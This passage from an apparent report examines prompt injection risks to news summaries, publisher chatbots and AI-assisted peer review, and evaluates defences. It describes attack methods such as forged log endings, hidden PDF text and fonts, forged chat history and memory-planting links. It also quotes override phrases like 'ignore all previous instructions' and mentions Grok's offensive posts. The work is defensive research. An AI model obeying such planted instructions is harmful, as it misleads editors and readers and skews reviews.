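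xAI first deleted the added instructions. It then simulated the posts and threads that had produced the bad replies, to confirm that Grok no longer responded the same way. It also added monitoring and further checks before release, rewrote parts of the surrounding software and promised to publish Grok's new instructions. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that xAI had already said, on the evening of the failure, that it was acting to ban hate speech before Grok posts.

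The thread describes extensive tests that xAI runs before it connects a new model to Grok. In this case, xAI had changed the software that assembled the model's instructions, not the model itself. The thread does not mention whether xAI ran the same tests on that update. A publisher that tests its tools only when it changes models could miss a similar fault.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Engadget reports that some of Grok's Nazi references came without any prompting, which an instruction to echo other users does not readily explain. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*, adds that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, over the 4 July weekend. The new text told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Echoing may therefore account for only some of the posts.

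### Why a steered summary can look normal

Grok's posts were conspicuous, and people noticed them within hours. A manipulated summary may show no sign of tampering, because every summary leaves things out. Suppose a water company sends a local newspaper its annual report, and page 30 records a sewage spill. If the newspaper's tool omits the spill, every sentence in the summary may still be true. The model may have left out the spill as a minor detail, or it may have followed a hidden instruction in the report to focus on investment. An editor can check a false statement against the report, but has to read the whole report to notice an omission, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

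Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured this kind of steering in computer security. Organisations keep logs of the traffic that reaches their networks, and some now use LLMs to label or summarise the entries for security staff. An intruder controls some of the logged text, such as the web address in a request, and can use it to give the model instructions. The researchers generated 120 artificial log entries of attacks, added planted text to each and gave them to GPT-4o mini. They counted a label as steered if the model marked the attack as benign, and a summary as steered if the model accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or described the activity as harmless despite evidence in the entry.

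| Planted text | Labels steered, no defence (%) | Summaries steered, no defence (%) | Summaries, entry marked as untrusted (%) | Summaries, marking and keyword filter (%) | Summaries, marking and fixed output templates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0 | 7 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| False claim of authority | 68 | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Forged end of the entry, followed by a verdict | 17 | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
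| Instruction disguised as encoded text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forged ending steered 96 per cent of undefended summaries but only 17 per cent of labels. By the researchers' count, none of the steered summaries explicitly labelled the attack benign; they left it out, played it down or stated that no action was necessary. That count can't be entirely right, because the paper's example of a steered summary describes the entry as routine traffic "classified as benign". Still, if such labels were rare, a check for them alone would have missed most of the steered summaries.

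Pandey and Bhujang did not test the same entries without planted text, but the model would probably not have overlooked many of the attacks in them. The disguised instruction steered none of the 120 summaries, so the model evidently reported the attacks when the planted text had no effect.

The attack probably worked better on log entries than it would on news sources, because an entry is short and contains one fact that matters, while a report or press release gives the model much more to work with. The researchers also tested only one model, released in 2024. The 96 per cent figure is therefore no guide to how often an attack on a newsroom would succeed. In a newsroom too, though, a summary can mislead in more ways than a label, because the model also has to choose what to mention and how strongly to put it. Summaries were not more vulnerable to every attack, as false claims of authority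 worked better on labels. As with hidden prompts in manuscripts, the wording of the attack made a great difference.

A summary can also mislead through its tone. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) tested plain requests for positive or negative summaries of news articles, using three sizes of Llama model. The requests changed the sentiment at every size, more strongly in the two larger models. Requests to focus on a particular topic had much less effect. These requests came from the user, so the experiment did not test injection. But if a model follows a similar planted request, it may be easier to make a summary more favorable to a company than to change its subject.

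Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, tested web pages, which are closer to what a newsroom tool reads. They built 141 pages in the style of news articles, blogs, reviews and similar material, then added a hidden instruction to a copy of each. HTML, the code behind a web page, can contain text that a browser does not display. The models were given both the HTML and the visible text and asked for a one-paragraph summary. The hidden instruction succeeded on 41 pages (about 29 per cent) with Llama 4 Scout and 22 (about 16 per cent) with Gemma 9B IT. Only four of the eight hiding places worked, including page descriptions, code comments and fully transparent text.

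In the paper's example, a hidden instruction to write like a pirate changed the style of a summary of customer reviews. The researchers judged success by reading each summary for signs of the planted instruction. Pirate talk is much easier to spot than a missing fact, so a test of subtler instructions might need a different method. Automatic comparison did not help much. On average, the summaries of the clean and altered pages were about equally similar in meaning for both models (0.698 and 0.695, where 1 means identical), although the instruction had succeeded almost twice as often with Llama. The pages were also artificial, and at least some contained meaningless filler. The study shows that instructions in a page's code can affect a summary, but the rates may not hold for real news pages or current models.

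### Evidence and guidance from newsrooms

Public evidence about prompt injection in newsrooms is scarce. A Search Engine Journal timeline of hidden instructions from July 2025 to August 2026 includes cases involving academic papers, calendar invitations, website buttons, résumés and a court filing, but no newsroom. Published tests of the tools newsrooms use are also hard to find. This gap is weak evidence that newsrooms are safe, because an editor who notices a missing fact will probably blame an ordinary model error, and a news organisation has little reason to publicise the mistake.

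The court filing in the timeline is the closest case, because reporters use such documents every day. In July 2026 a man who was suing a surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion containing an instruction in tiny white type for any AI model that processed the document to make its output agree with the filing. The court discovered the instruction because the paper copies had unusually large white spaces, and the judge sanctioned the man on 6 August, even though the attempt had not reached its target. By then, anyone could download the filings from the court system's website, as the news site 404 Media did. A newsroom tool that summarised new filings automatically could have picked up the instruction, even if he had not meant it for newsrooms.

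AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers a sample newsletter system with a threat model, a list of who might attack the system and how. The system collects articles from outside news feeds, has an LLM summarise them, combines the summaries and emails the result to subscribers on a schedule. The described process includes no step where an editor approves the newsletter before it goes out.

The threat model lists outside suppliers of bad data as a possible source of attacks, but its seven numbered threats mostly concern people who already have access to the system, such as someone who adds a feed that leads to malicious pages. None covers an outsider who plants an instruction in an article on a legitimate feed. The prompts do mark outside text as material to read, not obey. But in Pandey and Bhujang's test, the forged ending still steered 75 per cent of summaries despite similar marking.

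AWS relies on readers to notice any misleading summary that reaches a newsletter. A footer warns them that AI-generated summaries may be inaccurate, and a link lets them report errors. Readers may recognise a false statement about a subject they know well, but they cannot report an omission unless they have read the original article.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fooling a chatbot into breaking its rules is easier than you think*, a digital security newsletter for journalists, describes prompt injection as an unsolved problem. It advises newsrooms to limit what AI tools can access and to agree a policy on which accounts and data staff may connect to them. It adds that staff may be using AI without having chosen a dedicated tool, because many ordinary programs now have it built in. The advice focuses on protecting confidential material. It would limit what a planted instruction could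 expose, but it wouldn't help newsrooms tell whether a summary has left something out.

### Chatbots that answer readers

If a reader persuades a publisher's chatbot to write something absurd and nobody else is shown the answer, Willison's point about the audience applies, and the harm may not go beyond a screenshot. The risk is greater if one reader's text can change the answer another reader receives.

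Many website chatbots use retrieval. When a reader asks a question, the software searches a store of text from the site and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. If the store includes comments, someone can post an instruction below an article, and the software may later add it to a prompt.

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 plugins that supply chatbots to more than 10,000 websites. Fifteen could collect text from the site automatically, and none of these separated the owner's text from what visitors had written. A manual check of randomly chosen online shops found that about 13 per cent had already exposed their chatbots to outside material such as customer reviews. The researchers did not measure this for publishers, but a news site with an open comment section has the same kind of mixed content. Its owner could reduce the risk by keeping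 comments out of the chatbot's stored text.

Many of the plugins also misused role tags, the labels that mark how much authority a passage has for the model. Most did not give retrieved text the low-authority label intended for it. When Kaya and colleagues tested such mistakes, planted instructions made the chatbot do unauthorised tasks, such as writing computer code, in 25 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 25 per cent when the labels were correct.

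Eight plugins, used on about 8,000 of the sites, also sent the conversation history from the visitor's browser with each new question and did not check whether the visitor had altered it. A visitor could invent earlier messages, including ones that appeared to come from the operator. With these fake messages, attempts to make the chatbot behave in unintended ways were three to eight times as successful. The maker of the most widely used plugin fixed the faults after the researchers reported them, but many of the others remained vulnerable.

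The study deliberately left out the more expensive services that larger companies tend to buy, so its figures may overstate the risk at a big publisher. Strict standing instructions also blocked many attempts to change the chatbot's task. They gave much less protection when an attacker tried to control how the chatbot used other software, such as an order-lookup tool.

### Instructions on a publisher's own pages

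Readers also use their own AI tools on a publisher's pages. An assistant in a web browser may read an article together with the comments below it, much as Bing Chat's sidebar did in the experiments by Greshake and colleagues. An instruction in a comment could then change the summary the reader sees, even though the publisher's own systems worked as intended.

A publisher or its suppliers can also place instructions for the reader's AI assistant. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that companies were adding a second request to such links, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, for example for citations. Assistants with a memory feature keep notes between conversations, so a click on one article could influence which sources the assistant recommends weeks later.

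Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses, in fields including finance, health and legal services. One prompt asked assistants to remember a financial blog as the "go-to source" for cryptocurrency and finance. The researchers traced the practice to free tools advertised to website owners as a way to get more citations in AI answers. Some of these tools are website plugins, so a publisher could install one for its convenient button without realising what other instructions the link contains. An editor can see them by reading the full text of the link.

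Microsoft does not report how many of the 50 prompts succeeded. It says only that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot, its own assistant. It warns that an assistant that has stored one news outlet as the most reliable source could take all its headlines and framing from that outlet, while the user believes the overview is balanced. An assistant that trusts a site might also trust the comments there, and so give more weight to an instruction in a comment. Both effects are plausible, but the report presents no test of either.

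A wider search by Google suggests that most prompt injections on web pages are still crude. Its researchers looked for known injection patterns in a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. They found pranks, search engine optimisation, attempts to keep AI agents away and some malicious attacks, SecurityWeek reports. Malicious attacks increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The extract doesn't include a starting number, so the increase could be only a few pages. The search also left out social media, where the attacks on Remoteli.io's bot took place, and could not detect unfamiliar forms of injection.

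Google found that many of the initial matches were false alarms, often from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles that quoted injections to explain them. A publisher's legitimate articles about prompt injection may therefore trigger filters, and an assistant that summarises them may mistake a quoted example for a request.

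## Checking that the model reads what the editor sees

An editor who opens a PDF sees the rendered pages, but an LLM assistant usually receives text that other software has extracted from the file. Nobody at the journal normally sees that text. Hidden prompts in white type work because the two versions can differ. A journal can check for differences at intake, before any model reads the manuscript.

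### The two paths through a PDF

A PDF describes each page as a list of drawing commands. To draw a word, the commands give a position, a font and a series of character codes, and the font supplies a shape for each code. A viewer can therefore draw the letter R even if nothing in the file identifies the shape as an R.

To extract text from the file for a model, software has to convert the codes into letters. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain that the software first looks for a table in the font that assigns a letter to each code. If there is no table, it uses the names of the shapes, and if there are no names either, it uses the code itself. Developers have programmed these fallbacks differently, so two programs can extract different text from the same file. A PDF can also contain replacement text for a passage, to support screen readers and copying.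 Some programs use this text and others ignore it.

The PDF standard does not require the extracted text to match the page. Liu and Ming do not consider this a defect, because the separate text lets people search a document or have it read aloud, and the format is much older than LLMs. The risk arises when publishing software passes the extracted text to a model as if it were the page.

Ordinary tools can show some of this text. Nick Brown, who found the prompt in an SSRN preprint, told Retraction Watch that he searched the PDF for the word "Ignore" and zoomed in on the tiny text box that came up. Sören Auer, the NeurIPS referee, sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the hidden prompts visible, according to The Scientist. But a search finds only the words someone thinks to look for, and a PDF viewer or converter may not extract the same text as the journal's assistant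 does.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Liu and Ming looked for mismatches systematically. They started from a machine-readable version of the PDF standard, had an LLM propose places where programs might behave differently, and generated test files for each. In 72 of 532 groups of test files, the programs extracted different text from the same file. The researchers merged the groups that had the same cause and kept those in which the page looked normal. This left 25 "extraction gaps", 14 of which they had not found in earlier work on PDFs and LLMs. They do not claim the list is complete.

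Three of the gaps override the visible text. The page shows one word, but the font's table or the replacement text gives another. Li and colleagues' doctored font worked this way. A search for invisible text finds nothing in such a file, because every word on the page is visible.

Eleven gaps between what the model reads and what the editor sees involve hidden text. The words are in the file, but a person can't see them because they are white, transparent, tiny, covered by something else, beyond the edge of the page or on a layer that is switched off. The prompts found on arXiv in 2025 were of this kind.

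A PDF may store its text in a different order from the one people read. For a table with labels on the left and values on the right, the file may list the whole left column before the right one. Software that follows the file's order then separates each label from its value, even though it extracts every word correctly.

The remaining eight gaps affect font decoding. If the file's information about a font is incomplete, the page can still look right, but the extraction software has to guess the letters. It may return them in the wrong order, produce Chinese characters in place of English words or return nothing.

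### A test of integrity

Liu and Ming compare claims rather than characters, because extraction routinely alters spaces and line breaks and almost every manuscript would fail a character-by-character comparison. A claim is material if it affects the facts in a summary or the answer to a question. Let *V*(*D*) be the set of claims that a person can see in document *D*, and *X*ₑ(*D*) the set of claims in the text that extractor *e* produces. The extraction is sound if *X*ₑ(*D*) contains no material claim that is absent from *V*(*D*) or contradicts it. It is complete if *X*ₑ(*D*) includes every claim in *V*(*D*) whose absence would change the result of the task.

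Suppose a manuscript page contains this passage: "Eighty patients took part, half of them on a placebo. Symptoms improved in 12 patients on the drug and 11 on the placebo. Two patients on the drug died." The table shows how five versions of the extracted text would fare.

| Text that the model receives | Result |
|---|---|
| The same passage with different line breaks | Passes, since no claim has changed |
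| Symptoms improved in 32 patients on the drug | Not sound: contradicts the page |
| An extra sentence: a second trial confirmed the result | Not sound: the claim is not on the page |
| The numbers 12 and 11 in reverse order | Not sound: the placebo now appears to work better |
| No mention of the two deaths | Not complete: a summary would leave them out |

Changing 12 to 32 alters only one digit, so the number of altered characters is a poor guide to the damage. Whether a difference matters also depends on the task. The missing deaths would ruin a summary but not matter to a tool that only checks whether a paper includes a data availability statement.

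The same comparison can expose hidden instructions as well as claims, because a hidden request for a favourable review reaches the model but doesn't appear on the page. It can't catch visible instructions, because the editor and the model both receive them. A request in ordinary black type for AI reviewers to recommend acceptance would pass, and so would the appendix of directions for marking essays.

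### What commercial services receive

Liu and Ming ran their test files through 16 programs and conversion tools. Each gap produced a mismatch in at least one of them, and none avoided every gap. Among the ten programs that both display pages and extract text, Adobe Acrobat had the fewest mismatches, with 9, and PDFium had the most, with 22. Acrobat's figure is low partly because it failed to export text from several files, and the researchers did not count those failures as mismatches. The six tools that only produced text reproduced between 10 and 20 of the gaps.

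The researchers then tested whether the altered text affected a model's answers. They made one-page documents whose extracted text contained a false claim or answer that the page did not show, and asked seven commercial services to summarise the documents or answer questions about them. They sent each file ten times and counted a gap as exposed if the false content appeared in at least one answer. The false content never appeared in 1,260 further runs with the gaps removed. It included no commands, so the experiment did not test whether the models would obey a planted instruction.

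The table gives the number of gaps, out of 25, that each service exposed. Publishers' software would normally use the application programming interface (API), while an individual referee might use the web chat.

| Service | API | Web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (a different model on each route) | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
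| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

An attack counted as successful if the false content appeared in at least one of ten answers. Few of the results depended on this generous threshold. In 161 of the 169 successful combinations of gap, task and service, the false content appeared in at least eight of the ten answers, so a service usually either let it through consistently or blocked it.

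The differences came mainly from the software that prepares the file, not from the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ widely in ability but exposed the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.4 exposed 21 gaps through OpenAI's API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Running a model on the publisher's own computers would not solve the problem either. Text from 16 gaps reached the model in Ollama, a program for running models this way, and text from 17 did in LM Studio, another such program. A publisher therefore cannot judge its exposure from the model's name.

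The totals also give every gap the same weight, although authors are far more likely to use white type than an obscure font fault. Gemini 3 had the lowest total through the API, but that total included ten of the eleven gaps that hide text, so its low score offers little protection against the prompts that authors have used. The test documents were short and artificial, but in a separate check the researchers inserted 14 of the gaps into an existing PDF without changing how its first page looked, and each was extracted by at least one of the six text tools.

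Liu and Ming have released their test files, which a publisher could run through its own assistant. The files can also help identify hidden intake software, because different programs extract different text from them. Four pages were enough to tell all 16 programs apart. The test needs repeating after each update, since the results can change. GPT-5.5, for example, exposed three fewer gaps than GPT-5.4, which Liu and Ming attribute to a change in intake.

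### Removing invisible text

The most obvious defence is to delete any text that the page doesn't show. OpenDataLoader, an extraction tool for LLM applications, has filters for this, but in Liu and Ming's test it blocked only three of the eleven ways of hiding text. Kimi's intake software seemed to remove most hidden paragraphs, but it often kept a few hidden characters attached to a visible line, which could be enough to change a result in a manuscript.

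Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave 14 of the 25 gaps open, because overridden text, altered order and font faults require no invisible text. It would also remove some useful text, such as the invisible layer that often makes scanned documents searchable. And if the filter deletes a hidden prompt without recording it, the editor never learns that the author tried to influence the review. A journal that cleans files should therefore keep the originals and log what it removes, especially since the deleted text may be a conference's own hidden prompt.

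### Comparing the text with the page image

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts a picture of text into text. If software extracts a sentence from a file but the sentence is missing from the OCR output for the page, it may be hidden. *PhantomLint* (Murray, August 2025) presents a detector built on this principle.

PhantomLint divides a PDF or web page into blocks of text. A small language model compares each block with ten typical phrases, such as "give a positive review". If a passage is similar enough, the program runs OCR on an image of that part of the page. It raises an alarm only if words in the suspicious passage are missing from the OCR result. This works for any method of hiding text, because the program checks only whether the words are visible on the page. It found every hidden prompt in 26 test files that used a range of hiding methods.

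Requiring both conditions keeps false alarms low. OCR makes many mistakes, but most are in passages that don't resemble a prompt. A paper about prompt injection may quote dozens of prompts, but OCR can read them on the page, so the program avoids the false alarms that such papers caused in Google's search of the web.

Murray ran PhantomLint on the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025. It flagged three, all wrongly, for a false positive rate of 0.092 per cent. In two of them, OCR had misread non-English letters, and the third contained a long passage in very small print. He also collected 113 real documents with hidden prompts, mostly CVs and preprints, and six with visible prompts. The program detected all 113 and flagged none of the six.

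The way Murray collected his sample makes the perfect detection rate less impressive. He started with arXiv papers that Lin had identified, then found more documents by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". PhantomLint's list of ten phrases, all in English, contains that phrase and others like those in his searches. A hidden prompt with unusual wording was therefore less likely to enter the sample, and PhantomLint would also be less likely to recognise it.

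Murray chose the ICML papers because the organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted manuscripts, but his program found none. The authors may have removed the prompts from the final versions, or the program may have missed them.

PhantomLint covers only part of Liu and Ming's integrity test. A hidden sentence claiming that a second trial confirmed the result would probably not resemble any of the ten phrases, so the program would never compare it with the page. The program also looks only for words missing from the image, so it would overlook a visible sentence missing from the text, or the right words in the wrong order. Comparing all the text in both directions would cover more, but OCR errors would cause many more false alarms. Liu and Ming discuss a full comparison as a longer-term defence but do not report testing one.

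Speed is a smaller problem. PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop. At that rate, 10,000 submissions would take about 190 hours on one machine, and a large publisher could split the work among several.

### Giving the model only page images

A publisher can also turn each page into an image and give the model only the images, not the text in the file. Keuper found in 2025 that simple white-text injections fail against this method. Liu and Ming call image-only input the strongest defence against mismatches in the text layer, provided the service applies it consistently.

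Gemini's web chat showed why that condition matters. It exposed none of the 25 gaps in one-page documents, which suggests that it was reading the pages as images. When the researchers added harmless pages before the altered one, documents of 40 and 80 pages still exposed no gaps, but 120-page documents exposed 21 of the 25. The service had apparently switched to text extraction somewhere between 80 and 120 pages without notifying the user, perhaps because longer documents cost more to process as images.

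Most journal articles are shorter than 80 pages, but theses, books and manuscripts with long supplements may not be. A publisher that tested the service only on ordinary articles would wrongly conclude that it was safe for all files. The publisher can avoid depending on the supplier's choice by making the page images itself and sending those instead of the PDF.

A model that reads page images can still follow a visible instruction, and it may also read text that people overlook. Murray found that OCR could recognise type in a shade of white so close to the background that people could not see it, so he had PhantomLint blur low-contrast areas before reading them. A publisher that relies on page images may need a similar step, and should check how its model handles faint or very small type. Relying on page images also gives the editor no warning of hidden text, because the model never receives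 it.

### Scanning the file's structure

Liu and Ming also built a scanner that examines a PDF's code without drawing the page. It looks for features that can make the extracted text differ from what the page shows, such as replacement text, text that the viewer does not draw and incomplete font information. It ignores what the words mean, so a hidden prompt's wording and language do not affect detection. The scanner averaged less than 0.3 seconds per paper, compared with more than 20 seconds for drawing the pages and running OCR.

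The scanner raised a warning for all 25 gaps, but the researchers had written its rules for those gaps. It flagged five of seven sample files from another project. The other two put text in metadata or used invisible characters, which the scanner does not cover. It would not flag a visible instruction either.

The researchers measured how often ordinary files trigger the scanner by running it on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 published papers from security and AI conferences.

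| Type of warning | Web PDFs (%) | Academic papers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden text | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Hidden text | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Reading order | 1.53 | 3.08 |
| Font decoding | 0.24 | 6.81 |

Academic papers triggered far more font warnings than other documents because many scientists write in LaTeX, a typesetting system. LaTeX tools often embed fonts without the table that assigns a letter to each code. The page looks right, but extraction software has to work out the letters from other clues. The scanner reports the missing table because some of the font gaps depend on it. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of the font warnings, chosen at random. All 30 were harmless, and most came from LaTeX or related software. With a sample this small, the true share of harmful files could still be as high as about 10 per cent.

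A journal with 10,000 similar submissions would get around 680 font warnings. If it rejected those files automatically, it would mainly penalise people for using LaTeX. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner only to select files whose extracted text should be compared with the visible page. Warnings about reading order need the same caution, because ordinary tables and columns cause them.

Warnings about overridden and hidden text are much more useful for manuscripts. Overridden text triggered a warning for one paper and hidden text for about five, few enough for someone to inspect each by hand. The researchers treated all 4,722 papers as harmless, but many came from AI conferences in 2024 and 2025, so some of the hidden-text warnings may have been correct.

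### Training a detector on generated files

Developers can train a detector on examples instead of writing rules. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs for this purpose from 4,983 base documents. A third of the files contained a hidden prompt. The rest were harmless, and some were matched controls made from the same base documents as the files with prompts. These controls make it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising a template.

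The main detector used both the extracted words and features of the file's structure, such as text outside the page. On 2,919 files held out for testing, it caught 971 of 973 hidden prompts and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 92.6 per cent, and its recall, the share of hidden prompts it caught, was 99.8 per cent. Its F1 score, calculated from precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), was 0.960.

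The F1 score doesn't show how many false alarms a journal should expect, because attacks are much rarer among real submissions than in this test. The false positive rate was 4 per cent overall. On a subset of 973 files with prompts and their 973 matched controls, accuracy was 95.9 per cent, or about 80 errors, which equals the number in the whole test. All the false alarms therefore seem to have come from the controls, about 8 per cent of which the detector flagged.

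PromptGuard, which labels only the extracted text, caught just 25.2 per cent of the hidden prompts. As Thienpreecha and Subramanian argue, text extraction does discard evidence about where the words were and whether anyone could see them. But this may not be the main reason for the low score, since PromptGuard also missed most attacks in the plain-text benchmark by Jacob and colleagues. Two detectors that used only the file's structural features also performed poorly, with F1 scores of 0.502 and 0.651.

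A simple detector based on word frequencies achieved a perfect score, which the researchers rightly discounted. Their software had put fixed markers around every hidden prompt, and the detector had learned to recognise markers and stock phrases that a real author would not supply. They removed the markers before training the main detector. When they retrained the main detector with randomly shuffled labels, its F1 score fell to 0.500, as expected if its original result reflected a real difference between the files.

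In further tests, they left one type of attack out of the training data each time. The detector still handled several of the omitted types well, but not messages spelled out in the first letters of lines or words. For those, it scored the file with the message higher than its control in only 42.4 per cent of pairs, which is worse than guessing at random.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn that their results do not establish robustness in real use, against unfamiliar types of attack, or against attackers who adapt. All the files were artificial one-page documents, such as memos, forms, invoices and course handouts. None was a research manuscript, and the generator used only five font families. The test therefore does not show how the detector would react to the LaTeX fonts that triggered so many warnings in Liu and Ming's scanner.

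### What journals and submission systems run

Software already assesses some manuscripts as soon as they arrive. Silverchair, the company behind the ScholarOne Manuscripts submission system, advertises AI scores for a paper's novelty, rigour, significance and fit with the journal. It says the scores let editors decide on immediate rejections in minutes. Hidden text that reached such a tool could influence an editor's decision before the editor opens the file.

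The screening tools that publishers have announced address other problems. *Springer Nature expands its portfolio of research integrity tools* (2025) describes one that looks for awkward substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", which suggest that an author used paraphrasing software to avoid plagiarism detection. Springer Nature has donated another tool, which finds AI-generated nonsense, to the Integrity Hub, a shared screening service run by STM, a trade association of academic publishers. Both tools check how the text reads but not whether it is visible on the page, so they would be unlikely to flag a hidden request in fluent English.

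SCImago Lab advises publishers to extract the text of each submission, expose anything invisible and search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". This advice doesn't show that journals run such checks, though some may do so without announcing it, since publicity would help authors avoid detection. According to Murray, ICML's organisers found hidden prompts in papers they had accepted, so at least one conference has detected them by some means.

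A phrase search could easily have caught the hidden text in the paper that Taylor & Francis retracted in November 2026. According to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the text included the words "ignore all previous instructions". Either nobody searched the revised manuscript for hidden instructions, or the search failed. The authors had added the prompt during revision, so a check of the first submission alone would have missed it. Journals need to scan every version, including the final files used to produce the published article.

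## Marking and filtering untrusted text

Intake checks can't catch instructions that are visible on the page, and they will miss some hidden text. An operator that uses a commercial model can seldom retrain it to handle the instructions that get through, but it can change the prompt around the document or run a detector on the document first.

### Warnings, repetition and delimiters

The simplest safeguard is to tell the model, in its standing instructions, not to obey anything in the document. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested such warnings in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), using 1,000 artificial documents that each contained an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. The warning made almost no difference to GPT-3.5. It helped more with text-davinci-003, an older model, but many attacks still succeeded.

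Warnings did little to protect AI reviewers either. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* tested the effect of warning three models that a paper might contain hidden instructions. An attack counted as successful if it raised the overall score by at least one point. With the warning, the success rate stayed at 95 per cent for Qwen-3-8B, but fell from 95 to 90 per cent for Gemma 3 and from 72 to 68 per cent for GPT-4o. The warning also lowered the scores of clean papers by 2.8 to 4.05 points, probably out of a total of 80 across eight criteria. A more specific request may work better, such as Zhou and colleagues' detection step, which had the model copy out any suspicious text before scoring.

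Hines and colleagues also put a few examples of injections and correct responses into the prompt, which brought the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 below 5 per cent. They advise caution about this result because their examples resembled the attacks in the test.

An operator can also repeat the task after the document, so that the model receives the operator's instruction last. Hines and colleagues did not test this. With Gemini 3 Flash, Li and colleagues found that planted instructions worked best at the end of a paper, so repeating the task may help with that model. But the model can follow a reminder to review the paper and still comply with a planted request for a favourable review.

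Delimiters mark where the document begins and ends. Together with a warning, they roughly halved the attack success rate on GPT-3.5, which had been about 60 per cent. But an author who knows the closing delimiter can include it in the manuscript, making whatever follows appear to come from the operator. The forged endings in Pandey and Bhujang's log entries exploited the same weakness. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against relying on delimiters.

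The software can make delimiters harder to forge by changing them for every request. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, chose a pair at random from a prepared list each time. Suppose the list has *n* pairs, and an attack that guesses the wrong pair still succeeds with average probability *p*. An attacker who knows the whole list and makes one guess then succeeds with probability

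1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*p*.

With 100 pairs and *p* = 5 per cent, this risk is 5.95 per cent. With 1,000 pairs it is still 5.1 per cent, because a longer list only makes the delimiters harder to guess, and most of the remaining risk comes from attacks that succeed without forging one.

To reduce *p*, Wang and colleagues had a model generate variations on the delimiters that had resisted attacks best. Long strings of ordinary symbols with words such as "BEGIN" and "END" worked well, while emoji did not. In a test of 1,200 attacks on a summarising tool, 1.83 per cent succeeded with GPT-3.5, 1.92 per cent with GPT-4, 4.28 per cent with DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17 per cent with Llama 3. The paper's claim that the method stops over 98 per cent of attacks across models therefore holds for only two of the four. The researchers had selected the delimiters using variants of attacks from the same collection,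 so unfamiliar attacks would probably succeed more often.

### Spotlighting

Hines and colleagues use the term "spotlighting" for methods that help a model tell where text came from. Delimiters are the weakest because they mark only the start and end of a document. Datamarking puts a special character between words, and encoding rewrites the whole document in another notation, such as base64. In both cases, the standing instructions explain the change and tell the model not to obey text in that form.

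The table shows what each method does to a harmless sentence, and how often attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 summarised the test documents.

| Method | Text that the model receives | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | `The library reopens on Monday` | About 50–60% |
| Delimiters | `<<The library reopens on Monday>>` | About half of that |
| Datamarking | `The^library^reopens^on^Monday` | 3.1% |
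| Encoding (base64) | `VGhlIGxpYnJhcnkgcmVvcGVucyBvbiBNb25kYXk=` | 0% |

When the models answered questions about a document instead, attacks still succeeded 8 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and 1 per cent on GPT-4 with datamarking. Encoding gave the lowest attack success rates, but GPT-3.5 sometimes decoded the text wrongly, which made it much worse at its ordinary tasks. GPT-4 still performed well on most tasks. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models, and datamarking for the rest.

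An attacker who knows the marking character might imitate it, so the paper suggests generating a new random string for each request. Five characters drawn from a set of 30 give 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible strings. The paper also recommends placing marks at random points in the text, not just at spaces, because a passage without spaces would otherwise contain no marks. A journal that accepts manuscripts in Chinese or Japanese would need random placement anyway, since those languages normally have no spaces between words.

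These results come from models released by mid-2023 and a single, very simple kind of attack. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole response, so a proper summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. They report the same trends under a looser count, but the test could not measure whether a response looked normal and was slightly biased, which is a greater danger for a publisher.

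It's also unclear why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues suppose that it makes the boundary between instructions and data more obvious, but acknowledge they have no clear explanation. Google's researchers tried a version that inserted a marker every eight characters in emails, and conclude in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. They therefore expect it to be less effective in some languages. If they are right, marking may also give less protection against a polite request with no typical trigger phrase.

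Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5's accuracy on four standard tests, which included answering questions about short passages and classifying film reviews. But manuscripts also contain formulas, tables and reference lists, where the extra characters might do more damage. A journal can check by having its assistant assess the same clean papers with and without the marks.

### Training a detector and setting its threshold

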